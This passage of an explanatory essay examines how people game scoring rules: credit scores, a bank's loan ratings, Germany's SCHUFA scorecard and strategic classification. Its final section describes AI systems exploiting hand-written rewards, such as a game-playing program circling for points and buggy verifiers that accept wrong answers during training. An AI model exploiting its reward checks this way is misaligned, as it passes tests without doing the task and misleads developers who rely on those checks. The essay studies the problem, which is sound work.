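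There was also a statistical reason to keep the accounts. Avery and colleagues estimated that dropping them would change most people's scores very little but might make the scores worse at predicting default. People who share a card with a careful relative may tend to be careful too, so the accounts were useful for prediction as long as few people rented them.

More recent evidence suggests that authorised-user accounts now earn too many points, at least for young adults. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analysed 16 years of credit data on people whose relatives had added them to a card, often before they were old enough to borrow. These young adults began with scores about 30 points above those of others their age, without any credit activity of their own (Money, 2026). The boost, which the researchers call "nepo credit", ranged from 22 to 42 points,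 depending on how long the person had been an authorised user.

With the extra points, authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. By the researchers' rough estimate, 30 more credit score points would save about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000.

They were also riskier than their scores implied. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had the same initial score without this help. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Their scores fell to a more accurate level after a few years, but by then many had already taken out a loan on the better terms.

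Most of the parents were presumably trying to help their children, not to mislead a lender. But a scorecard cannot distinguish a parent from a paid stranger, and the lender's losses do not depend on the motive. The practice is also spreading. About 16% of 21-year-olds are authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

The two studies are compatible, because an authorised-user account can be some evidence that a person is a safe borrower and still earn more points than that evidence justifies. If so, reducing the weight given to these accounts would be better than removing it. The right weight would probably keep falling as more families learned the trick, but a fixed scorecard keeps the weight that suited earlier borrowers.

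### Loan officers who change the figures

Someone other than the borrower sometimes enters the data. Many banks base lending decisions on a formula so that staff cannot favour friends or misjudge applicants. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that used such a formula. Loan officers typed in an applicant's details, and a computer returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the computer rejected the loan, and the officer could not overrule it.

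A loan officer could change the figures and ask for a new rating. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but a little-used risk-management system, which most officers did not know about, kept them all. The researchers obtained its records for 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 loan officers between May 2008 and June 2010. The officers had requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application.

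The officers had a reason to try again because their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid them. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so getting an applicant past the cut-off mattered far more than improving the rating.

In May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The loan officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the rating was 12. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. When the officer changed the debts to €19,000, the rating no longer met the cut-off. The officer entered €10,000 again and booked the loan.

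A single case could be unusual, but the bank also created a natural experiment on 1 January 2009. Worried about the economy, it moved the cut-off from 14 to 11 without changing the rating formula or the officers' sales targets. If officers were only correcting typing errors, the extra attempts should not have moved with the cut-off.

| | Before January 2009 | From January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rating the bank accepted | 14 | 11 |
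| Average attempts when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts when the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Default rate at the cut-off rating, one or two attempts | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Default rate at the cut-off rating, three or more attempts | 12.2% | 10.1% |

The jump in attempts moved with the cut-off. Applicants with a first rating of 12 had passed easily under the old standard but just failed under the new one, and officers made 0.83 more attempts per application for them than before. Applicants rated 15 or worse were now too far from passing to be worth much effort, and the number of attempts for them mostly fell.

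Honest correction is unlikely to explain most of this, because loans that needed many attempts defaulted more often in their first year than others with the same final rating. Correcting errors should have made the ratings more accurate, so the two groups should have defaulted at about the same rate. The difference was statistically significant only at the cut-off, where a better rating meant a fee instead of a rejection. The first rating also predicted default better than the change that followed it.

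Two other results also suggest gaming. Defaults were higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, as we would expect if officers were trying out numbers rather than checking documents. Defaults also rose when officers reduced an applicant's recorded debts and expenses. Leaving out a debt is easier than inventing an asset or extra income, which requires a supporting document.

The evidence also shows which inputs were safe from gaming. An applicant's rating combined several parts, including the applicant's record with the bank and a score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. Officers could not edit either of these, and neither changed significantly between the first attempt and the last. The improvement came from the part based on income, expenses, assets and debts, which the officers typed in. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more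 on account records. The bank used one formula throughout, so the difference came from who could change each input and how easily.

The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it toward the end of the year.

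The bank could have prevented much of this without changing the rating formula. It checked a random sample of documents after granting loans, but it could have used its existing list of attempts to check every application with more than two. It could also have made bonuses depend partly on repayment.

### Germany's published score

In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a public scorecard, which is a large live test of whether a scorecard can still predict well when people know how it works. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it replaced formulas that used about 250 data points with a single score based on twelve criteria. Consumers can look up their data for free and add up the points themselves.

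IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* lists the criteria, and Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update* gives the points for each. The maximum total is 999.

| Criterion | Maximum points | How a borrower could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| No payment defaults | 264 | Pay bills on time |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | Apply less often, or make all applications within 28 days |
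| Inquiries from other companies, past 12 months | 99 | Buy less on account |
| Age of current address | 94 | Stay there for up to 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | Keep a card for up to 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | Keep a contract for up to 20 years |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | Take out fewer |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | Pay the loans off |
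| Property loan or guarantee | 55 | Take out a mortgage |
| Identity check | 38 | Show an identity card to a bank |
| Age of most recent credit line | 36 | Wait |
| Credit status | 19 | Repay loans |

Default history is worth the most points and is also the hardest criterion to fake. A borrower with no recorded default gets all 264 points. Someone who has settled a default gets 100 at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two, and someone with an unsettled default gets no score at all. The four criteria based on age are worth 280 points in total, and borrowers can't speed them up.

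The criteria that are easy to game are the identity check and the two counts of inquiries, which together account for 254 points, about a quarter of the total. An inquiry is a company's request to the bureau for information about someone, for instance after that person applies for a credit card. People who make many applications default more often, but a person can delay or reschedule an application without becoming any less likely to default.

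Under SCHUFA's rules, three card applications spread over a year earn 0 of a possible 117 points, but three within 28 days count as one and earn 82. According to Expatica, the top class begins at 776 points, so the 82 extra points would lift someone with 700 into it. The rule is meant to keep people from losing points when they compare offers, but it equally helps someone who wants three new cards because they are running out of money.

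A slower way to game the score is to get a credit card at 18 and keep it. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a card and none to those whose first card is less than six months old. The application can lower the score by another 35 points, so a careful borrower initially scores worse with a new card. After 15 years the card earns 81 points, even if it was never used.

SCHUFA ignores accounts that a person uses but does not hold, so a borrower cannot buy a credit history through someone else's current account. This closes the nearest German equivalent of the American authorised-user loophole, at least for current accounts.

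Some inputs can lower a person's score when their credit risk has fallen. According to SCHUFA, someone who has lived at the same address for ten years gets 63 points for it and loses them all by moving. If they move for a better-paid job, their score falls even though they have become safer to lend to.

Two of SCHUFA's changes should affect gaming in opposite ways. In the simple model from the first section, the distortion from an input grows with the square of its weight. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in its old score for banks to about 20%, which in that model cuts their distortion to about a quarter. But it also reduced the number of inputs from 250 to twelve, so each carries more weight on average. If all inputs had equal weights and were equally hard to move, this would multiply the total distortion by about 21. Neither condition holds, so this figure is not a forecast,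 but it shows how important it is to put the weight on inputs that are hard to move.

### What SCHUFA and its critics report

SCHUFA wanted people to be able to change their scores. Huertas lists "influenceability" among the four principles behind the reform, with explainability, transparency and fairness. SCHUFA also advertises tips for a better credit rating through a partner's app. Letting people influence their scores is reasonable if they do it by paying their bills on time, but they can also use the same published table to gain 82 points by choosing a date.

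The bureau says that the new score predicts default about as well as the old ones, and that tests by its business customers confirm this. It reports that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. The designers gave up some accuracy for clarity. During development, they told heise online, in *NextGen Scoring*, that newer data had improved the score's predictions considerably, but that removing hard-to-explain factors would cancel that gain. They kept logistic regression and rejected more complex AI models, also for clarity.

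These tests cannot show how well the score withstands gaming. Business customers could try it from April 2025, but consumers could not see it until March 2026, so the borrowers in the earlier data had no published table to respond to, as in Gamba and Hennesy's model.

Consumer advocates have mostly complained about fairness. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, is based on cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. One man with no debts and more than €300,000 in available funds scored only 695 points. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account. A 22-year-old objected that being young counted as a risk.

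Some people told the advisers that they felt forced to plan around the score, for example by not switching providers. This is the closest thing to evidence of gaming so far, though it isn't what people usually imagine gaming to be. A customer who stays with an expensive bank to protect a few points doesn't become a safer borrower, and may even end up slightly poorer. vzbv selected striking cases and warns that they don't show how common such behaviour is.

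Other companies have started to help people improve their scores. *Your credit score, finally understandable*, a free online tool, offers tips and forecasts the user's points over the next 24 months. The demand for such tools suggests that people want to raise their scores, but some will do so by repaying debts rather than by gaming the score.

Nobody appears to have measured whether gaming has weakened the score, and it is probably too early to do so. Defaults take time to appear, and people who borrowed in the first month will not complete a year of repayments until spring 2027. The reward for gaming is also still limited. By March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's old industry scores had switched to the new one, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. A good test would compare people with equal scores before and after publication. If the later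 group defaulted more, and the increase was largest among people with many points from inquiries, gaming would be the likely reason.

Lenders can also see information that consumers cannot. According to reporting by the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR, discussed in IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), banks can buy a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights. Business customers can also buy up to 40 further items of data, such as the number of a person's loans. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* notes that regional banks add factors of their own. IT Finanzmagazin accepts that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 loan, but criticises SCHUFA for promising complete transparency while also selling other measures. The extra data make gaming the public score less likely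 to succeed. They will also make the German test harder to interpret, because the unpublished information could explain a lender's low losses.

### When a higher score is deserved

People can respond to a scorecard by becoming better borrowers. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman describe an experiment with more than 400,000 people repaying student loans. Some received messages telling them they could look up their FICO score. They made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose.

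A credit score is right to reward borrowers who pay on time to raise their score. The usual way to have a bill recorded as paid on time is to pay it on time, so effort spent on this input mostly improves what lenders care about. A borrower could still game it by paying the lenders who report to the bureau and neglecting a landlord who doesn't.

Products that promise a better score are harder to classify. With a credit-builder loan, the lender typically holds the money in a locked account until the borrower has repaid it, so the main thing the customer gets is a record of payments. Completing the payments could show discipline, or it could be a way to buy points. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2019), Zinman, Karlan and colleagues randomly encouraged some people to take out such a loan. On average, it had no effect on their scores or on whether they had one. People who already had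 other loans did worse, perhaps because they had another monthly payment to make.

These cases suggest sorting inputs by whether they are harder for bad borrowers to meet than for good ones. Paying on time gives the lender money and is harder for people in financial trouble, so it still separates borrowers after everyone has read the formula. Joining a relative's card or bunching applications is about as easy for a bad borrower as for a good one, so the points increasingly go to people who have a helpful relative or have read about these methods online.

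### Scores that change the borrower

A credit score can affect the risk it measures, although the distinction between gaming and improvement assumes that it does not. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) shows that a low score can worsen a borrower's finances, which can lead to the default that the score predicted.

One study used a rule in an American credit score that counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. A borrower whose second inquiry comes just inside the limit therefore has one counted inquiry, and a borrower who is a day late has two. These borrowers are otherwise alike on average, and the rule changes their scores without changing their credit reports, so comparing them isolates the effect of the score itself.

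An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had serious problems on their files, such as past defaults. For the latter group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling.

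A struggling borrower who knows the rule and makes both applications in the same fortnight keeps five points for a reason unrelated to careful borrowing. But those points may themselves make default less likely, so the trick can partly justify the higher score, which complicates the case against gaming. The young authorised users in the Rice and Wisconsin study did not justify their scores in this way, since they fell behind more often than others with the same score.

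A scoring company's incentives also depend on how it measures its own performance. Suppose 10 of 100 people with low scores and 4 of 100 people with high scores would default regardless of their scores. If having a low score pushes three more people into default, the gap between the groups grows from six to nine, and the score seems better at telling bad borrowers from good ones. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company aiming for accurate forecasts would want to limit the defaults its score causes. A company aiming to separate defaulters from everyone else would have no reason to limit them, because they improve its results.

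## Publishing the rule, hiding it, and the cost of moving its inputs

SCHUFA now publishes its points, while the formulas behind most American credit scores remain secret. To compare these policies, we need to know how people respond to a rule they can read and to one they have to guess. Computer scientists study this with a model called strategic classification.

### Strategic classification

In the version by Hardt and colleagues, the decision-maker first announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then decides whether to change their inputs, at a cost that both sides know. The decision-maker wants each decision to be correct for the person's original inputs. Acceptance is worth 1 to a person and rejection −1, so someone who would be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and will change their inputs enough to get in if that costs less than 2.

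The school from the first section, which admits children by the number of books at home, might want children from homes that started with more than 100 books. If a place is worth the price of 30 books to every family and the school announces a cut-off of 100, every family with more than 70 books will get in. If it announces 130, families that started with more than 100 will buy any books they need to reach it. For families that started with fewer, the extra books would cost more than the place is worth.

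The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule. But families that started with between 100 and 130 books have to buy extra books that nobody will read.

Hardt and colleagues give a method that learns such a rule from examples, and prove that the rule's error can get as close as one likes to the lowest possible. The proof covers costs that work like the price of books, where each set of inputs has a price and people pay the difference between the set they have and the set they move to. For costs in general, finding even a nearly best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast method can find even a rule that small changes would not improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same.

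Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site. A spammer can easily add words or capital letters, but removing the link or phone number defeats the purpose of the message. The researchers assumed that removing a link costs ten times as much as adding a word, on a common scale, and simulated spammers who responded to the filter. Their rule beat a standard linear one even with only a little gaming, and even when the spammers' true costs differed from the assumed ones. Because the researchers invented both the costs and the spammers' responses, the test shows only that the method can work despite wrong guesses about costs.

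### When gaming changes the order

Many rules give a score instead of a yes or no, and each extra point is worth something, such as a slightly larger loan. In the model from the first section, a person moves an input by its weight *w* divided by its manipulation cost *c*. If *g* stands for 1/*c*, and so measures how easily that person can game the input, the person moves it by

*d* = *gw*.

Applicant A has a true input of 5 and cannot game it. Applicant B has a true input of 3 and a *g* of 3.

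| Applicant | True input | *g* | Input shown when *w* = 1 | Input shown when *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

B overtakes A when 3 + 3*w* exceeds 5, which happens when the weight *w* is above two thirds. B therefore moves ahead at a weight of 1 but stays behind at 0.5, where it also has less reason to game.

If both could game equally well, A would stay ahead at any weight, as in the first section.

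Lowering the weight on an input that some people can easily move can therefore restore the order, but the rule then makes less use of the information that input gives about honest people. Suppose the lender also uses a second input that nobody can change, and a borrower's true quality is the sum of the two. Applicants C and D are both honest. C has 5 on the first input and 2 on the second, for a true quality of 7, and D has 3 and 3.5, for 6.5. With a weight of 1 on both inputs, C correctly ranks first. With a weight of 0.5 on the first input, C scores 4.5 and D scores 5, so the lower weight that put A back ahead of B also wrongly puts D ahead of C.

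BM25 makes a similar trade-off through saturation, where each repeat of a word adds less to a document's score than the one before. A credit bureau would also make this kind of trade-off if it gave fewer points for authorised-user accounts.

### The case for secrecy

People cannot work out how far to move an input if they do not know its weight. Defenders of secrecy often point to tax audits and airport screening. If a tax office announced that it audited every return with deductions above $20,000, cheats would claim $19,999.

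Cofone and Strandburg reply that the threat of gaming is seriously overstated, because harmful gaming requires all the conditions listed in the first section. Publishing a rule also reveals less than it may seem to. Borrowers already know that missed payments count against them, so they would learn only the exact number of points.

They also warn that organisations have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. A secret formula can hide bias or carelessness from regulators and the public, and the risk of gaming gives organisations a convenient excuse not to disclose it.

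Their argument is stronger for lending and school admissions than for search, where word counts meet all the conditions for harmful gaming. Hiding a word-counting formula would not help much, though, because any spammer would guess that the query's words matter.

### The price of opacity

Keeping a rule secret can also make its decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the rule's error rate when people respond to their guess at it, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If this price is positive, the decision-maker would do better to publish the rule.

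Suppose the school keeps its cut-off of 130 books secret, and families guess that it is 125. Those that started with between 100 and 125 books buy enough to reach 125, and the school turns them away. Those with between 125 and 130 think they already qualify, so they buy nothing and fail too. The school loses every child from a home that started with between 100 and 130 books, because families guessed five books too low.

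If families guess 135 instead, the damage is much smaller. Those that started with more than 105 books reach 135 and get in, though some buy more than they need. Only those that started with 100 to 105 books give up, because they think a place would cost too much. A small error in people's guesses can cause a large error in the decisions, particularly if they guess too low.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule raises its error rate (a positive "price of opacity") whenever secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. If the published rule misjudges 5% of people, secrecy can correct at most those 5%. If secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, at least 7% must be new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least two percentage points.

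Secrecy can also improve the decisions. In this model, it only turns acceptances into rejections, so it helps if most of the people it shuts out should have been rejected.

To estimate how much hiding a rule increases its errors in a realistic setting, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site where people lend to each other. The rule used six facts that borrowers could change, such as card utilisation and the number of credit inquiries. Each simulated borrower saw a sample of other requests with their outcomes, guessed the rule from these and changed their own figures accordingly.

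Keeping the rule secret reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw only a few examples, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096, far more than a real borrower could collect. With few examples, the lender also rejected roughly half of the good borrowers it would have approved under a published rule. One simulated borrower would have been approved without changing anything. Nearly all of this borrower's contacts had been refused, and the borrower guessed the rule wrongly, changed the figures and was refused.

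These borrowers were computer programs, and "good" meant that they had a favourable risk score from Prosper, not that they repaid. The lender had also raised its bar because it expected everyone to game the rule skilfully, which few people could do without seeing it. The result is a good argument against hiding a rule whose bar has been raised in this way, but it does not show that a lender with an ordinary rule should publish it.

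### Probing a secret rule

People can work out a secret rule if they can test it. Suppose a rule adds up ten weighted inputs and reports the score. One application gives a starting score, and ten more, each with one input changed, reveal all ten weights. If the rule reports only approval or refusal, each test can still halve the range in which the cut-off lies, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The loan officers described in the previous section did something similar when they typed in new figures until a loan passed.

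Borrowers can also work out a hidden rule from outside. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied an African phone-based lender for several months. The fraudster used 30 SIM cards to generate data, worked out the lender's rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Before SCHUFA published its score, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer it.

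Secrecy therefore makes gaming harder, because people must first learn the rule by spending time, submitting applications that fail or hiring an adviser. In the linear model, a person who knows the rule gains *gw*² by gaming and spends half of that in effort, so the net gain is *gw*²/2. At a weight of 1, applicant B's net gain is 1.5. If learning the rule takes the equivalent of 1 unit of effort, secrecy deters everyone whose *g* is below 2, but not B. It thus deters only the people who would have gamed least.

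Hiding the rule also favours anyone who can reuse what they learn about it. A fraudster with 30 accounts has to find out the rule only once, while an honest borrower would have to do so for a single loan application. Publishing the rule probably increases the total amount of gaming but makes people's ability to game more equal, and differences in that ability are what distort the ranking.

Secrecy protects a rule better when testing it is dangerous or slow. Someone who wants to carry a weapon through airport screening, for example, cannot safely make thirty trial runs.

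### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 Kenyan smartphone owners to test published and secret rules. They built a phone app with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 facts about how people used their phones, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. In one message, they offered a participant up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the participant had a high income.

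The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when this use did not affect their pay. They then measured how easily people could change each habit by randomly offering rewards for single actions, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The table shows some of the estimated costs, with *c* defined as in the first section. The last column divides one cent by *c*.

| Action | Cost *c*, in cents | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
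|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Making a call that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People also differed in how easily they could change their habits. Participants at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. This kind of inequality put B ahead of A.

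For each trait the app had to guess, the researchers fitted two linear rules with at most three inputs each. They fitted the ordinary rule with LASSO, a standard method that fits weights to data and sets the less useful ones to zero, and assumed that people would keep using their phones as before. For the robust rule, they used the measured costs to predict how people would respond to any set of weights, and chose the weights that would be most accurate after that response.

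In the income rule, for instance, LASSO deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because people with higher incomes sent fewer texts. The robust rule cut this deduction by 73%, because texts are easy to change. It cut the reward for making a call, which is harder to change, by only 13%. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts as an input.

In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the two rules and either hid it or published it. Participants with a published rule saw the formula in plain language and a calculator that showed how much they would earn. The table gives the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true traits, averaged over all the traits.

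| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Published rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly less accurate on honest behaviour, as expected from the example of C and D. Once the rules were public, its error was 11% smaller than LASSO's, a statistically significant difference. Compared with keeping the ordinary rule secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule instead raised it by 9.3%.

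The most robust published rule in the experiment was therefore both learned and transparent. The researchers did not test a handwritten rule, but they did simulate leaving out every input that people can easily change, as a careful person writing a rule might. This made the rule harder to game but removed useful information, and the rule did worse than one that kept those inputs at a lower weight.

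Both rules in this experiment were also more accurate when hidden, so the price of opacity was negative, the opposite of what Ghalme and colleagues found in their simulation. One likely reason is that payments rose smoothly with the score, so there was no raised cutoff for people to narrowly miss. Another is that people who couldn't see the formula guessed badly. They moved inputs in the rewarded direction in only 38.5% of the estimated changes, compared with 75.4% for people who could see it. But they had little time to learn, because each offer lasted less than a week. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months.

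The rules also predicted some traits very poorly. In a separate analysis, ten phone habits together explained only 2.6% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been nearly as accurate as using the income rule. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to published weights than about how well a lender's actual score would hold up.

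Few organisations can run such an experiment before they write a rule, but rough cost estimates may be good enough. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different actions, and in their appendix they use these guesses to build another robust rule. For income, the predicted error of a published rule was $3.88 with LASSO, $3.64 with the guessed costs and $3.59 with the measured ones. For intelligence, the guessed costs made no difference.

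### Fixed and retrained rules

Many companies respond to gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining it, or refitting its weights to recent data. This can work, but an extension of the linear example shows that it can also lead to a repeating cycle of gaming and retraining.

Suppose that a lender uses one input, which equals a borrower's true quality when nobody games it and has a variance of 1. Half of the borrowers cannot game it, and the other half have a *g* of 6, whatever their quality. At weight *w*, gaming adds 0 for the first half and 6*w* for the second. The lender can subtract the average of 3*w* from everyone, but the remaining differences add 9*w*² to the input's variance. Someone who fits a new weight to these data by ordinary regression gets

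1/(1 + 9*w*²).

The rule's average squared error, once people have responded to it, is

(1 − *w*)² + 9*w*⁴.

The first term is the information lost by using a weight below 1, and the second is the distortion from gaming.

| How the lender chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the input | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits it to honest data | 1 | 9.00 |
| Retrains once | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Retrains twice | 0.92 | 6.38 |
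| Keeps retraining | Alternates between 0.13 and 0.87 | Alternates between 0.76 and 5.24 |
| Chooses the best weight and keeps it | 0.33 | 0.56 |

When the lender gives the input a high weight, people game it, and the lender sees from the data that it is unreliable. The lender then lowers the weight, and people stop gaming. The input looks reliable in the next data, so the lender raises the weight again. Over time, the average error is about 3, which is three times what it would be if the lender had ignored the input.

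A fixed weight of one third avoids this cycle, but only if the lender commits to it even when it looks too low. Under that weight, a regression on the latest data would give 0.5. If the lender switched to 0.5, people would game more and the error would rise from 0.56 to 0.81.

Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three inputs, designed to make gaming matter a great deal. The first rule had an average squared error of about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced this to about 1,500, the next round brought it back to 4,200, and the rule was still alternating after a thousand rounds. The robust rule had an error of about 7. Yet each retrained rule had an error of less than 2 on the data used to fit it, so a company that tested its rules only on past data would have thought each one very accurate.

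Retraining did less harm in simulations based on the Kenyan data. After about four rounds, the retrained rule was nearly as accurate as the robust rule. Further rounds made it slightly less accurate for income, and eventually made it less accurate for intelligence than if nobody had retrained it. Fitting each new rule to the data from all earlier rounds, instead of only the latest, can also reduce the swings.

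A fixed rule has the opposite weakness, because it depends on how hard its inputs are to game, and that may change. The weight of one third is best only while half of the borrowers have a *g* of 6. If a new tool tripled their ability to game, the error under the same weight would rise from 0.56 to 1.44, and the lender would do better to ignore the input. Search engines faced such a change when web hosting became cheap enough for people to run link farms.

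So even a well-designed fixed rule needs occasional revision. Its owner can remeasure how easily people can move each input and set new weights accordingly, instead of fitting them to the latest data. This approach matters most where mistakes are slow to appear. A social network can see how users respond to a new ranking within days, but a lender may wait a year to learn which loans have failed, even though fraud can cause it large losses within hours.

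## How AI models in training exploit hand-written rewards

People game the rules that lenders and search engines use. AI models in training exploit their rewards in a similar way, and many AI developers now compute those rewards with a short hand-written program.

### Training against a programmed checker

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a coding exercise with tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

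1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with some randomness so that the answers differed.
2. A program, the verifier, compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. It gave a reward for correctness and another for using the required format.
3. The training procedure compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
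4. It adjusted the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

The strength of the push in the last part is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose that *k* of the 16 answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Each rewarded answer then gets a push of

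√((16 − *k*)/*k*).

If four of the 16 answers are rewarded, each of the four gets a push of 1.7. If only one is rewarded, it gets a push of 3.9. If all 16 earn the same reward, none gets a push.

This formula depends only on the rewards, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is reinforced as much as a right one. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where the 16 answers may all be wrong. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of them, that answer gets the strongest reinforcement possible.

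The method clearly works when the verifier is reliable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek chose programmed checks for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack neural reward models in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers an earlier model, describes checking by rules as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This is the same belief about fixed rules described in the first section.

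### The boat that scored well without finishing

A well-known failure of a hand-written reward predates RLVR. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of a program that was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and steered its boat in circles. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress towards the finish.

The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

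The game counted the points correctly, so there was no programming error to fix. The score presumably worked well enough for human players because most of them wanted to finish the race anyway, but the program's training rewarded only points.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a bonus for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn. Such a bonus can change which strategy is best unless it is potential-based. In the simplest case, every position has a fixed value and the program earns the change in value as it moves. A boat that gains ten points by moving forward would then lose ten by going back, so a full circle would earn nothing, whereas every circle in CoastRunners earned more points.

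The boat's reward worked as written but measured the wrong thing. Hand-written rewards can also fail because the checker has a bug or the model can tamper with it.

### Bugs in the checker

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) searched verifiers for bugs before any model trained on them. For each of three kinds of task, Ray wrote one verifier with deliberate bugs and a stricter one, then generated wrong answers that such bugs might let through.

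| Task | One of the planted bugs | Wrong answers accepted by the buggy checker | Wrong answers accepted by the strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number in the response as the answer | 83% | 0% |
| Commands to other software | Checks that the required fields exist, but not their contents | 87% | 0% |
| Short programs | Accepts the right text on the screen in place of a working function | 56% | 0% |

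Ray planted the bugs and chose answers to trigger them, so these rates do not show how common such bugs are. Ray also ran a simple search that repeatedly kept the answer templates with the highest rewards and varied them. Against the buggy arithmetic checker, the search reached an average reward of 0.97, although only 15% of its answers were correct. Against the strict checker, it averaged 0.76, and every rewarded answer was correct. A developer who looked only at the reward would have preferred the buggy checker.

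Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the correct value without presenting it as the final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on how strictly the task requires a marked final answer. A second checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses in the test, while math-verify could read 90. The second checker rejected no correct answers here, but a checker that reads fewer formats is more likely to reject them.

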